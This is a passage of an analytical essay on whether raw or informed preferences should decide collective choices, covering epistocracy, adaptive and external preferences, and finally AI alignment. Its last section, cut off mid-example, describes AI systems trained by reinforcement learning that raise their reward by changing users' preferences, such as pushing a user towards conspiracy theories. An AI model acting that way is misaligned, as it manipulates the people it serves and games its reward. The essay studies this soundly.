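But suppose that 40 of the members are thrifty, including 28 of the 40 who have read their meters. Three quarters of the thrifty members favour B, compared with one quarter of the rest, and reading the meter makes no difference in either group. These assumptions produce the same survey results, 24 out of 40 and 21 out of 60, but if everybody read their meters, B would still get 45%. A statistician who had asked about thrift could have controlled for it and found no information effect.

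Research on climate policy has a similar difficulty. Petrova (2026), in *Research links environmental policy support to factual knowledge*, describes a study in which left-leaning people generally scored higher on a test of climate knowledge, and scores were associated with views about policy. But *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) concludes that support for climate policy depends more on existing ideology than on whether people understand the details. If a model left out ideology, its estimate of the effect of knowledge would include the effect of ideology too.

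The statistician has to decide which characteristics to hold constant as part of the person and which ones information might change. She can't hold constant everything she can measure, because if she included all of people's political attitudes, there would be nothing left for knowledge to change. Ahlstrom-Vij shows how much this choice matters in the 2017 referendum data.

| What the model holds constant | Shift towards Remain |
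|---|---|
| Demographic details | 6.3 points |
| Demographic details, party and union membership | 5.1 points |
| All of these and authoritarian attitudes | 2.5 points |

The survey measured authoritarian attitudes by asking about the death penalty, tougher sentences and young people's respect for traditional British values. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks it is better not to hold these attitudes constant, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether people develop an authoritarian disposition. If so, the 2.5-point estimate omits part of the effect of knowledge. But if people have the attitudes first, and the attitudes make them both less interested in politics and keener to leave the European Union, then the 5.1-point estimate is too high. A survey that measures everything at the same time can't show which is true.

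He suggests averaging several reasonable models. All three point towards Remain, which is some reassurance. The smallest shift, added to Remain's actual 48.1%, would give it 50.6%.

Estlund worries more generally that some unknown factor may accompany education and bias such estimates. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that critics should name the factor so that a better model can include it, and that no electoral system would pass if they demanded certainty instead. He is right that certainty is too much to ask, but adding three questions about authoritarian attitudes halved his estimate, which gives reason to suspect that factors he did not measure would change it too.

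### Whether informed conservatives and liberals agree

Information effects can also be hard to interpret when liberals and conservatives respond differently to information. Bartels argued that the strong plurality in favour of President Bush's 2001 tax cuts was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance". Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2007), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, looked at conservatives and liberals separately and found that well-informed conservatives and Republicans supported the tax cuts strongly. They thought this refuted Bartels. He replied in *Homer Gets a Warm Hug* (2007) that their analysis, like his, implied that a fully informed public would have been lukewarm at best.

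Both findings can be true. Suppose half the public is conservative and half is liberal, and 65% of conservatives and 55% of liberals support a tax cut, so 60% of the public supports it. If full information raised support among conservatives to 80% but lowered it among liberals to 20%, overall support would fall to 50% and the tax cut would lose its majority.

In this example, ignorance explains why the tax cut has a majority but not why conservatives want it, so it would be wrong to tell a conservative that she supports it only because she doesn't understand it. Lupia and his co-authors insisted that citizens have reasons for their opinions, and Bartels answered that the reasons are sometimes misleading or misinformed. Both are right, but an average for the whole public doesn't show whose reasons are bad.

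Informed people on the two sides would move apart perhaps because they understand better which policies fit their values, or perhaps because they have spent more time listening to their own party. The political scientist John Zaller found that the best-informed people are the most ideologically consistent and the most likely to reject messages that don't fit their ideology. If listening to their own party explains the gap, setting *k* to 1 simulates a more partisan public. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers the first explanation, in which people sensibly rely on specialists who share their basic values.

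Critics have also suggested that people who know a lot about politics become dogmatic. Ahlstrom-Vij responds with a computer simulation of 500 people who each hear 100 political claims. The less knowledgeable believe everything, while the knowledgeable believe only what comes from their own party. If 30 of the claims are true, the first group believes 40 more falsehoods than truths on average. The second group ignores about half the claims, so it believes only about 20 more falsehoods than truths. Dogmatism therefore protects people when most of what they hear is false. But this depends on both parties being equally truthful. If only 10% of the claims from a person's own party were true, and 50% of those from the other party, she would do no better than someone who believed everything.

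### Checking the model against people who learn

Researchers can also give people information and see whether they change their minds. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the regression method with deliberative polling on the same respondents and got broadly similar estimates. With both methods, knowledge made a large difference to individuals' opinions. Much of this cancelled out across the public, but collective opinion still shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

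This agreement is some of the best evidence for the model, because the two methods have different weaknesses. An unmeasured trait like thrift can bias a regression, but it can't easily explain why the same person gives a different answer after a weekend of discussion. A moderator might sway a discussion group, but that wouldn't affect a regression on survey answers. The agreement is slightly awkward for Ahlstrom-Vij, though, since he thinks a weekend is too short to make people informed in the way his model requires.

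Older research suggested that facts rarely change political attitudes because people explain away those that don't suit them. According to *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), more recent studies find that people usually move toward the evidence. But whether an election was honest is a question of fact, and people can correct their beliefs about it without changing which policies they want.

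An experiment on gun control comes closer to testing preferences. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025), Stagnaro and Amsalem randomly assigned some of 1,011 participants to receive a large set of facts, both for and against their existing views, and paid them a little to learn them. Learning the facts made people's attitudes more moderate, and the effect was still visible a month later.

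In the tax-cut debate, by contrast, well-informed conservatives remained strong supporters. The two results may differ because the issues do, or because people who follow politics on their own seldom choose a balanced set of facts. If the second explanation is right, a regression on quiz scores estimates what the public would want if everyone followed the news as today's well-informed people do, whereas the experiment shows what people want after a balanced briefing. A statistician would then have to specify which of these she means by "the informed public."

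NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments with American adults in which details about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but making people think harder did not. This supports Gilens's emphasis on specific facts and suggests that the cooperative would do better to show members their meter readings than to urge them to reflect.

### Paying people to find out

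If people don't study politics because their votes rarely matter, the organizers of a vote could give them another reason to study. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) propose adding a bet. Each member of a randomly chosen committee predicts the margin of the vote and then votes, and the majority decides. The organizers pay generously for accurate predictions but pay nothing for voting a particular way.

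A member who expects the meter readings to influence her neighbours then has a reason to find out what they show, and she may also learn something about her own flat. The scheme only has to get members to learn enough that their remaining mistakes are unrelated and so cancel out.

Camara and colleagues prove that schemes of this type nearly always choose the better option if people respond to the incentives in a favourable way, and otherwise do no worse than picking whichever option looked best beforehand. But the simple version with a majority vote needs strong assumptions, and the proofs assume the organizers can recruit as many people and spend as much money as they like. A cooperative with 100 members could do neither, but it could offer a modest reward for good predictions. If Ana studied every meter in the building and still ticked A, the cooperative would count her vote for A.

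## Giving the informed more power, and the replies

A reward for good predictions still lets members vote while ignoring the meters. The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that voting this way wrongs everyone who has to live with the result, and that it is legitimate for the law to prevent it. He defends epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge.

### A right to competent decisions

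Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines three juries. One convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, another because of a conspiracy theory, and the last because he is a Muslim. Brennan argues that because of how the jurors decided, it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even against a guilty man. Similarly, a doctor who lets a witch doctor pick a drug from the letters in alphabet soup wrongs the patient, even if it is the right drug.

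Brennan derives the competence principle from such cases. It holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if those who decide are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury that decides one case incompetently wrongs that defendant even if it decides its other cases well.

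Brennan applies the principle to elections because governments can ruin people's lives and citizens can't opt out of what they do. A majority that chooses a president at random, or because of a candidate's race, imposes its choice on the better-informed minority and on children and resident foreigners who had no vote. Each voter holds only a tiny share of this power, but Brennan thinks he can still ask any fellow citizen what justifies giving that person even a tiny share of power over him.

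This is the question Estlund asks the expert, applied to the voter. Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but says he needs only the reverse claim, that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power over others. But taking votes from some people gives more power to the rest, so Brennan still has to explain why those who keep their votes may rule those who lose them. If the cooperative disqualifies 60 of its 100 members, each of the other 40 goes from a hundredth of the power to a fortieth, and the 60 must obey rules they had no share in making.

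The jury analogy also fails when it comes to the remedy. When a court throws out a verdict, the defendant goes free or gets a new trial. Somebody has to govern after an election, so throwing out votes always replaces the voters' choice with other people's. Critics add that vetting millions of voters would cost far more than vetting twelve jurors. These objections don't refute Brennan's complaint itself. If Ana's carelessness raises her neighbours' bills, they have a grievance against her, whether or not anyone may take away her vote.

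### Extra votes, exams and adjusted votes

John Stuart Mill wanted nearly everyone to vote, but he wanted educated people to have more votes than others. Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* defends a modern version, with the widest possible suffrage and votes weighted by competence. Brennan's paper discusses an exam, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. Brennan has also described enlightened preference voting, in which everyone votes and a model of informed preferences, like the one Althaus used, determines the result.

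These designs can produce different results from each other and from a raw count. Suppose again that 40 of the cooperative's members have read their meters and 24 of those 40 favour rule B, while 39 of the other 60 members favour rule A. A member must know her own meter reading to pass the exam.

| Rule | For A | For B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 55 | 45 | A |
| Two votes for each member who passes | 71 | 69 | A |
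| Three votes for each member who passes | 87 | 93 | B |
| Only members who pass may vote | 16 | 24 | B |
| Model that compares the two groups | 40% | 60% | B |
| Model that also allows for thrift | 55% | 45% | A |

Whoever sets the number of extra votes or chooses the model therefore picks the winner. Mill wanted to limit the extra votes so that the educated could never outvote everyone else. In the cooperative, giving the 40 even two votes each would break that limit, because they would have 80 votes against 60.

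### Everyone is heard and no vote decides

Brennan classes enlightened preference voting as a form of epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij, who calls his own version "modelled democracy", thinks this is a mistake, because nobody loses the vote or gets extra votes. Interviewers would meet every voter, ask about her views in detail and test her knowledge, and the model would use all the answers. He expects people to find the interview more engaging than ticking a box. He also cites research by Tom Tyler suggesting that people will accept decisions that don't reflect what they said, as long as they feel heard.

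Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that the model follows people's own wishes. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that cutting immigration will help the economy, so she chooses a policy that does so. When she learns the truth, her own choice will trouble her more than a stranger's identical choice would. He concludes that she acted against what she really preferred all along.

Berlin warned about this step from what someone would choose to what she already wants, and regret supports it only in some cases. The woman regrets her choice because she has learned the facts and still has the same goal. When Ana learned the facts about her flat, she had nothing to regret, since she had found another reason to favour A. Ahlstrom-Vij escapes the charge of paternalism, though, because he would correct votes for the sake of everyone they affect.

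He is right that the model does not change who can vote, but whether the people still rule depends on how their answers affect the result. He would not model an electorate of fewer than about 1,000, so suppose a town of 3,000 voters is deciding whether to build a tram. A thousand score zero on the quiz, a thousand get half marks and a thousand get full marks. Support for the tram in these groups is 40%, 50% and 51%, or 47% overall. A logistic regression on the quiz scores alone estimates that 52.5% would support the tram if everyone had full marks, so the town builds it.

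Now suppose 300 of the lowest scorers change their minds and support the tram. Actual support rises to 57%, but the estimate of informed support falls to 47.4%, and the tram loses. The estimate falls because greater support among people who know little makes it appear, in the model, that knowledge reduces support.

The interviewers listened to all 300 people, but those people's support for the tram helped to defeat it. A statistician could avoid this by estimating support separately at each score. But then, among people with the same demographic details, only the answers of those with full marks would affect the result. Either way, a well-informed person's answer counts for much more than a badly informed person's. Modelled democracy differs from rule by an educated class because it adjusts for how many people of each kind live in the town, but Brennan's label still fits it better than Ahlstrom-Vij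 allows.

It would also change what politicians do. Ahlstrom-Vij expects parties to appeal to the modelled public instead of the actual one. In the tram example, a party could lose because it persuaded people.

### Who passes the exam

Estlund first aimed his demographic objection at Mill. He argues that people with more education may share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good, perhaps because so many of them are rich or white. He worries that an unrepresentative electorate might make worse decisions, and he thinks a reasonable person could fear this even if it turned out to be untrue. He does not think such an electorate is necessarily unjust in itself.

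Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalize the point with an analogy from medicine. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have more heart disease than people who don't, because they were at higher risk to begin with. Similarly, even if knowledge improves the judgement of everyone who acquires it, knowledgeable people might still vote worse than average if whatever led them to acquire it also biased them.

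The cooperative's exam would work like this if thrift explained the members' views, because 70% of those who have read their meters are thrifty, compared with 40% of all members. The exam would then be turning a win for A into a win for B by giving thrifty people a larger share of the vote. Thrifty people may be right about heating, but the exam didn't test that.

Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has given a good reason to expect the average voter in an epistocracy to choose better than the average voter in a democracy, though she might.

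In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons (2025) answers that this scepticism applies to democracy too, because people who know little about politics have biases of their own. If we lived under an epistocracy, we would have no better reason to expect universal suffrage to improve decisions. The same doubt would have counted against Mill's claim that society would benefit from letting women vote, and it counts against current proposals to give young people more power because they will care more about the future. Gibbons argues that democracies' generally good record can't show what will happen when a particular reform empowers a particular group.

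This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who defends democracy by arguing that voters choose well. It is less of a problem for someone who counts raw preferences out of respect for the people who hold them, or because losers need to know how many people oppose them. Women who demanded the vote did not have to prove that they would use it better than men.

Estlund also requires that any basis for distributing political power be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan gives the example of Sally, who would fail the exam because she knows nothing about the candidates, but who may vote sensibly by following her well-informed sister. Somebody else might object to economics questions in an election where civil liberties matter far more.

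Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that this makes exams unjust. But he thinks voting ages are unjust for the same reason, since some 17-year-olds are more competent than some adults, and hardly anybody considers them a great wrong. He thinks universal suffrage is worse, and compares it to enforcing the verdicts of juries we know to be incompetent.

The comparison with voting ages makes the exam look fairer than it is. Everyone spends the same number of years below the voting age, but an adult who keeps failing an exam might never vote. Brennan replies that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. But the effort required, unlike a person's age, depends on who writes the questions, and a government could make the exam harder for its opponents.

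### Informed partisans

Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, points out that the people who know most about politics also tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisanship tends to corrupt political thinking. An exam that kept out uninformed voters might therefore leave strong partisans in charge.

Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, looks more closely at experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in which more knowledgeable participants were keener to seek out arguments for their own side and find fault with the other side's. But participants counted as knowledgeable if they scored in the top half on a 17-question quiz, and an epistocracy could set a much higher standard. The least knowledgeable participants were no more moderate, either. Taber and Lodge thought they showed less bias because they lacked the motivation and ability to defend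 their opinions, rather than because they were fairer.

Gibbons concedes that there is little evidence about how real experts reason about politics. He suggests testing people for fairness as well as knowledge, for instance by seeing whether they can state the best case for a view they oppose. That might work for a small council with the power to veto laws, but he admits that testing a whole electorate would probably cost too much. His solution therefore does little to support voter exams or plural voting, which would replace an equal count of everyone's votes.

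### What the informed may not know

The political theorist María Pía Méndez argues that well-informed voters may lack information about everybody else. *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons 2022) explains that Méndez grants that these voters could choose sensible policies, but doubts they would know how less informed citizens want those policies carried out. The 40 members who have read their meters might be right that metering saves gas but not know that the older members want to pay a fixed sum each month.

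Gibbons replies that making a policy work takes factual knowledge, and that its gains might outweigh whatever an epistocracy lost by ignoring people's wishes. An easier exam would also let in a more varied electorate. He is right that Méndez has not shown the loss to be larger than the gains. But a policy meant to serve people can fail because it gets their wishes wrong, and then the missing information is as relevant as any fact about gas. The objection is most damaging to exams, since plural voting gives politicians at least some reason to listen to everyone, and Ahlstrom-Vij's interviewers would ask people what they want.

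A quiz also can't show whether people will use their knowledge decently. Brennan's own principle requires voters to be morally reasonable as well as informed. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) argues that moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it are much harder to test for than political information.

Even decent, rational experts can be incompetent in a way that no exam would detect, like the chemists who each tested one glass of a town's contaminated water and voted that it was safe. Cato compares such experts with people who vote at random. Townspeople who tossed coins would be right half the time, whether or not the water was safe. The chemists would almost always be right if the water was safe and wrong if it was contaminated. If the two cases are equally likely, the chemists would also be right about half the time overall, but nearly all their mistakes would be the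 more dangerous kind, calling contaminated water safe.

Cato notes that real examples of such signals are easy to find. If a candidate has dementia, for example, few voters may ever see a clear sign of it. His result depends on voters not sharing their evidence, and it is not an argument for coin-tossing. The members of a small expert committee can share what they know, but disqualifying the other voters does not help if the chemists still vote without conferring.

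### What anyone has tried

Somin agrees with Brennan about how little voters know, but doubts that anyone knows enough to run an epistocracy well. He and others also fear that whoever controlled it would abuse it. He writes on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that he and Caplan would both rather limit government than hand power to a small elite.

Brennan concedes much of this. A ruling party might use the exam to keep its opponents from voting, and the countries best able to run a fair exam may be those that need it least. He would trust Denmark more than Italy to run one, but he thinks Italy needs it more. He hopes that citizens would watch the examiners closely, since attempts to take away people's votes make them furious. But the officials in charge of the exam would choose the people who could remove them from office, which would give them a stronger reason to cheat than most officials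 have.

*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* defends unrestricted suffrage on the grounds that restricting it cannot guarantee a competent decision. That standard is too strict, since universal suffrage can't guarantee one either. Brennan needs only to show that exams would probably do better, but he says nobody knows whether they would. The United Kingdom, New Zealand and Ireland have used some form of plural voting, but Gibbons thinks these schemes were too unlike the modern proposals for us to learn much from them.

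Better evidence supports giving experts narrower powers. The economist Garett Jones argues that independent central banks produce lower inflation and steadier growth than banks under closer political control, and that appointed city treasurers manage money better than elected ones. Gibbons relies on these examples but acknowledges that they lend little support to voter exams or veto councils. A central bank has a fairly definite task, and its independence was usually granted by elected politicians, who could revoke it. Someone who favors counting raw preferences can accept such a bank, much as the cooperative's members could vote to hire an engineer.

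Brennan has shown that a raw count does harm, and that the harm falls partly on people who voted carefully or could not vote. A defender who counts Ana's mistaken vote should admit that it may harm her neighbours. But nobody has shown that an exam, extra votes or a model would harm them less. Brennan suggests trying an exam in one American state first, perhaps New Hampshire. The experiment could show whether the state's debts fell or its economy grew. It could less easily show whether the new electorate had chosen the right balance between, say, lower taxes and better schools, because the people who failed the exam might have wanted a different one.

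## Preferences shaped by oppression or hostile to other people

More information might not change some preferences, so critics of raw preferences give other reasons for discounting them. A voter could pass Brennan's exam and still ask for very little because she has never had the chance of anything better. Another could vote to keep a minority out of the public library because he despises its members, even though he passed the same exam.

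### The fox who stopped wanting grapes

In the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes out of reach and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. A planner who cares only about satisfying wants would still see no loss in keeping them from him.

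Elster thinks this creates two problems for anyone who judges policies by whether people get what they want. If people's wants adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so their wants could not help anyone choose between policies. And even if the fox is content without grapes, he would have been better off with some.

A defender of raw preferences can agree that the fox should have had the grapes, because her thesis is about who decides. The other problem is harder for her. If people come to like whatever they have, they may vote against a reform before it happens and for it a year later.

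Adapting one's preferences can also be sensible, as when a runner with bad knees learns to love swimming. An official who wanted to discount adaptive preferences would have to distinguish this kind of adjustment from resignation to an injustice that somebody could correct.

### Women who did not complain

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children. She did not protest, because she saw all this as the way things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was bad but believed women had to put up with it. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

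Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented, and they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum rejects what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and that society should decide by aggregating them. She thinks it implies that women who don't agitate for clean water don't need it. She also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them. She proposes that constitutions guarantee everyone certain central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and without violence,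 while leaving people free not to use them.

In criticizing welfarism, she too quickly infers what the women preferred from what they put up with. Someone who drinks dirty water because there is no other kind may still choose clean water if she is offered both. Jayamma didn't waste time wishing for equal pay, but she might have voted for it. In such cases the women needed better options, and a raw count of their preferences could have served them well. Vasanti's case is more difficult, because when she believed that abuse was part of a wife's lot, she might have voted against a law that would have protected her.

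### Whether a government may change what people want

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, argued in his essay *Democracy and Shifting Preferences* that a democracy need not take private preferences as given. According to Ferejohn's *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* (1993), Sunstein would override the preferences people show as consumers when those preferences conflict with their considered judgements about what their society should be like, when the preferences have adapted to unjust conditions, or when a habit such as an addiction harms a person over her lifetime.

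A defender of raw preferences can easily accept the first case. If people vote to fund serious television and then watch something else, their vote is as much a raw preference as their viewing. Adaptation is a more serious problem for this view because it can also affect what people want as voters.

Ferejohn replies that even someone who thinks a government's authority comes entirely from its citizens' preferences need not always object when the government tries to influence those preferences. He also describes a more cautious view, which he calls Burkean. Burkeans agree that institutions shape what people want, but they doubt that anybody can predict the effects, or that politicians would choose well even if they could. But Ferejohn points out that markets and social customs shape preferences too, and that Burkeans have no general reason to trust these more than governments. To know whether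 a government should intervene, we would need a theory that predicts what would happen either way.

This is a fair answer to people who treat existing preferences as natural. But a government, unlike custom, has a motive to shape preferences in its own favour, because the people it influences can vote it out. The programme in Andhra Pradesh looks fairly innocent in this respect because it led the women to demand more from their officials. It would deserve much more suspicion if it had made them more content with dirty water.

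### Silencing people a second time

Suppose a village of 1,000 voters must choose between a clean water supply and a road. The voters include 400 poor women who have always used a dirty well, and 240 of them vote for the road. The other 600 voters split 320 to 280 for the road, so it wins by 560 to 440.

An official suspects that the women have adapted to the well. If he sets aside all 400 of their votes, the road still wins, by 320 to 280, but only better-off people have a say. If he sets aside only their 240 votes for the road, the water supply wins by 440 to 320, but a poor woman's vote counts only if she agrees with him.

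Either way, women who have gone without clean water also lose their votes because of it. They may have had a good reason to choose the road, for instance if it leads to a hospital, but an official who has decided that their preference is a symptom of deprivation is unlikely to ask why they chose it.

Nussbaum knows that critics call this kind of feminism antidemocratic and ask who its supporters are to tell real women what is good for them. She answers that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's wish for basic liberties, so refusing to criticize existing preferences may serve democracy badly. This is right, but we can criticize a preference and still count it. Nussbaum thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not have gone back.

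The defender can therefore welcome the programme and count the women's votes both before and after it. She has more trouble explaining why the government should have started a programme that apparently nobody in the village had asked for. Her best answer is that a wider electorate had chosen the government, and that the programme left the women free to reject what they heard.

### Preferences about what other people should have

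Suppose the cooperative has a spare room. Forty members would use it for prayer, 35 would use it as a gym and 25 would use neither. The manager adds up how strongly people feel, scoring each prospective user's wish at 10 points. The prayer room gets 400 points and the gym gets 350.

Then 20 of the 35 gym users say they would also enjoy seeing the worshippers go without a room, and the manager gives each of them another 5 points for that. The gym now has 450 points and wins. The manager has counted these 20 people twice, once for what they want for themselves and once for what they want their neighbours not to have.

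Ronald Dworkin called a preference personal if it is for a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it concerns what other people get. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Dworkin's example of a white applicant who favours a segregated law school. His preference is personal if he wants a better chance of getting in, and external if he favours segregation because he despises black people. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences was a form of double counting, because a person's chance of getting what he wants would then depend on how much other people respect or like him.

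The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring these preferences is *under*counting, since it leaves out part of what some people want. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove. Dworkin later explained that "double counting" only summarized his argument, which was that a procedure that weighs everybody's wishes equally can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews' wishes should count for less. Chang doubts that counting the Nazi's wish would be a strict contradiction, because a person can think a theory false and still feel bound to count its supporters' wishes. But such a person would be harming people for the sake of a theory he rejects, merely because it was popular.

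Hostility can decide an ordinary election even though nobody's vote counts twice. If only the people who would use the spare room voted, prayer would beat the gym by 40 to 35. If 15 members who would use neither also vote for the gym because they dislike the religion, the gym wins by 50 to 40.

Dworkin's distinction also covers kind preferences. Ana's preference for rule A after her evening with the neighbours is external too, because she held it for the sake of the retired man. Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, which covers sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He wrote that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". He thought our duty to satisfy other people's preferences came from goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

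Harsanyi's rule would count Ana's concern for her neighbour. But it would also count the preference of a white man who wishes black people well but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. Chang would exclude this preference because it shows unequal concern for others, and Harsanyi later excluded all external preferences. Anyone who filters preferences this way has to decide how much partiality is too much, since a parent who votes for better schools is also partial.

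Some utilitarians answer that no filter is necessary, because the victims of persecution suffer far more than their persecutors gain. Chang replies that this depends on the ratio of persecutors to victims. If each victim loses 1,000 points and each persecutor gains one, persecution produces a net gain when there are more than 1,000 persecutors for every victim.

### Filtering votes or limiting results

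Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, compares two ways of dealing with hostile preferences. An input filter removes them before the count. An output filter, such as a constitutional right, counts every preference but rules out certain results. Goodin thinks rights are not enough, because a state that counts a wish to humiliate people disrespects them even if a court then blocks the result.

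He looks for reasons that people could accept for having their preferences laundered. If someone is ashamed of his prejudice and wishes he didn't have it, ignoring it respects another of his preferences. People may also agree to stop meddling in each other's lives if everyone else does. And they often launder their own preferences in public. Anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand found that people's votes often differed from what they had said beforehand, and that the good of the community mattered more to them as the discussion went on.

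For the prejudices that remain, Goodin proposes only a limit on debate. Legislatures already stop their members from insulting one another, and he would extend these rules to stop them from giving racist reasons. Representatives could still vote exactly as their constituents wanted, so votes based on prejudice would still count. Goodin admits that this arrangement might be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks it would help protect people's self-respect.

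Going much further would be difficult, because ballots don't record reasons. *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (Dworkin, 1981) considers people who object to pornographic posters in the street. They may dislike how the posters look, worry about their children and also think that people who enjoy pornography are depraved. Dworkin argues that even unlimited research could not separate these motives, because our words for motives are not precise enough.

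Dworkin's solution is a right to moral independence, under which nobody may suffer a disadvantage merely because officials or fellow citizens think his way of life is ignoble or wrong. When motives are mixed, he suggests that the law could forbid *serious* damage to a person if the only justification is a preference that probably contains such contempt.

In the cooperative, that rule would stop a majority from banning prayer in members' own flats. It probably wouldn't get the worshippers the spare room, since going without it is a smaller loss and 35 people really wanted a gym. Rights leave some of the effects of prejudice in place. A filter could in theory remove these too, but somebody would have to judge the motives of all 50 people who voted for the gym, and wrongly rejecting 11 votes would change the winner. Rights seem the better choice, because a court can see whether the cooperative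 has banned prayer without judging anyone's motives.

Whether a defender of raw preferences can accept rights or a filter depends on how much authority she gives those preferences. If she thinks they alone should settle every decision, she must reject both remedies, although she could let members vote for rights that they can later repeal. If she treats raw preferences as the default, she can readily accept rights, because everyone's vote still counts and anyone who wants to overturn the result has to show that it violates a right. Unless officials also publish the unfiltered total, a filter suits her less well because it changes the default itself. If she treats raw preferences as one input among several, she can accept both remedies.

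Someone also has to write the rights, and a determined majority can usually amend a constitution. Riker, who feared majorities, relied on inherited constitutional limits. Goodin finds it encouraging that Americans who care little for some of their constitutional rights have made so few serious attempts to repeal them.

### A fixed floor for AI

Kazeev and Phan want developers to give AI systems minimum standards that no public can vote to remove. A system should try to solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful, and should refuse if there is no such way. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not make up a satisfied customer. Within these standards, it can adapt to local opinion on questions such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

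They argue that the floor is necessary because harmful views are so common. Citing the World Values Survey, they report that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe was never justifiable, and that about nine in ten in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through personal connections. They also cite the 2018–19 Arab Barometer survey, in which acceptance of homosexuality ranged from 5% to 26% across the countries surveyed in the Middle East and North Africa, and a 2014 UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

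Some of these figures don't show what majorities want. People who say that jobs go to the well connected are describing their country, and someone who lost a job to the manager's cousin would say the same. The UNICEF figure implies that most adults don't think physical punishment is necessary, although in some countries a majority does, so a developer's answer would depend on whether they counted the whole world or those countries separately. The figures on homosexuality are much better evidence of hostile majorities.

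But the floor is poorly designed to protect people from that hostility. A chatbot could express disapproval of same-sex couples without misstating a fact, saying anything it represents as false, or helping anyone break the law. Kazeev and Phan write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated". Something like Dworkin's right to moral independence would protect a minority more directly. The floor does better with physical punishment, because an accurate chatbot would tell parents about the evidence that such punishment harms children.

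Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that the floor lacks democratic legitimacy by arguing that majorities have often supported discrimination and that a legitimate procedure can produce bad norms. Both points are true, and Horn would accept them. But good norms can also come from people with no authority to impose them, which is why Estlund asks who made the expert boss. Kazeev and Phan's complaint about haphazard samples is a good reason to draw better samples, but not to stop counting people's preferences.

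They would publish each version of the floor with its rationale and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This is better than a secret rule, but somebody still has to decide which challenges succeed. They think no new institution is needed, since benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. The public does not vote on any of these directly.

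Kazeev and Phan could give a more democratic answer. If people do aspire to the floor, as they maintain, developers or legislators could put it to a vote and expect to win. The floor would then have much the same standing as a constitutional right the public had adopted. If the public voted it down, Kazeev and Phan could still defend it as good policy, but they would find it harder to present it as the public's own aspiration.

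## How AI systems change the preferences they are meant to follow

If developers put a minimum standard for chatbots to a public vote, many of the voters would already be using chatbots. Suppose a company asks its 1,000 users whether its chatbot should volunteer political opinions, and 400 say yes. The company switches the feature on anyway. A year later 600 say yes, and the company announces that it is doing what most of its users want. The announcement is true, but some of those users may want the feature only because they have got used to it.

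According to the circularity objection to raw preferences, if an AI system helps form the preferences its developers then align it with, counting those preferences may only ratify the system's own influence. Ruan (2026) writes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Schumpeter blamed the manufactured will on groups that created it deliberately. An AI system could shift its users' preferences without anyone at the company intending it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises its score.

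### A system that scores better by changing the user

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual mathematics assumes one fixed rule for rewarding the system's actions, as if users never changed their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the reward for an action depends on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

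Their simplest example is Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. Each day a system either shows him some or does nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the system's action like this:

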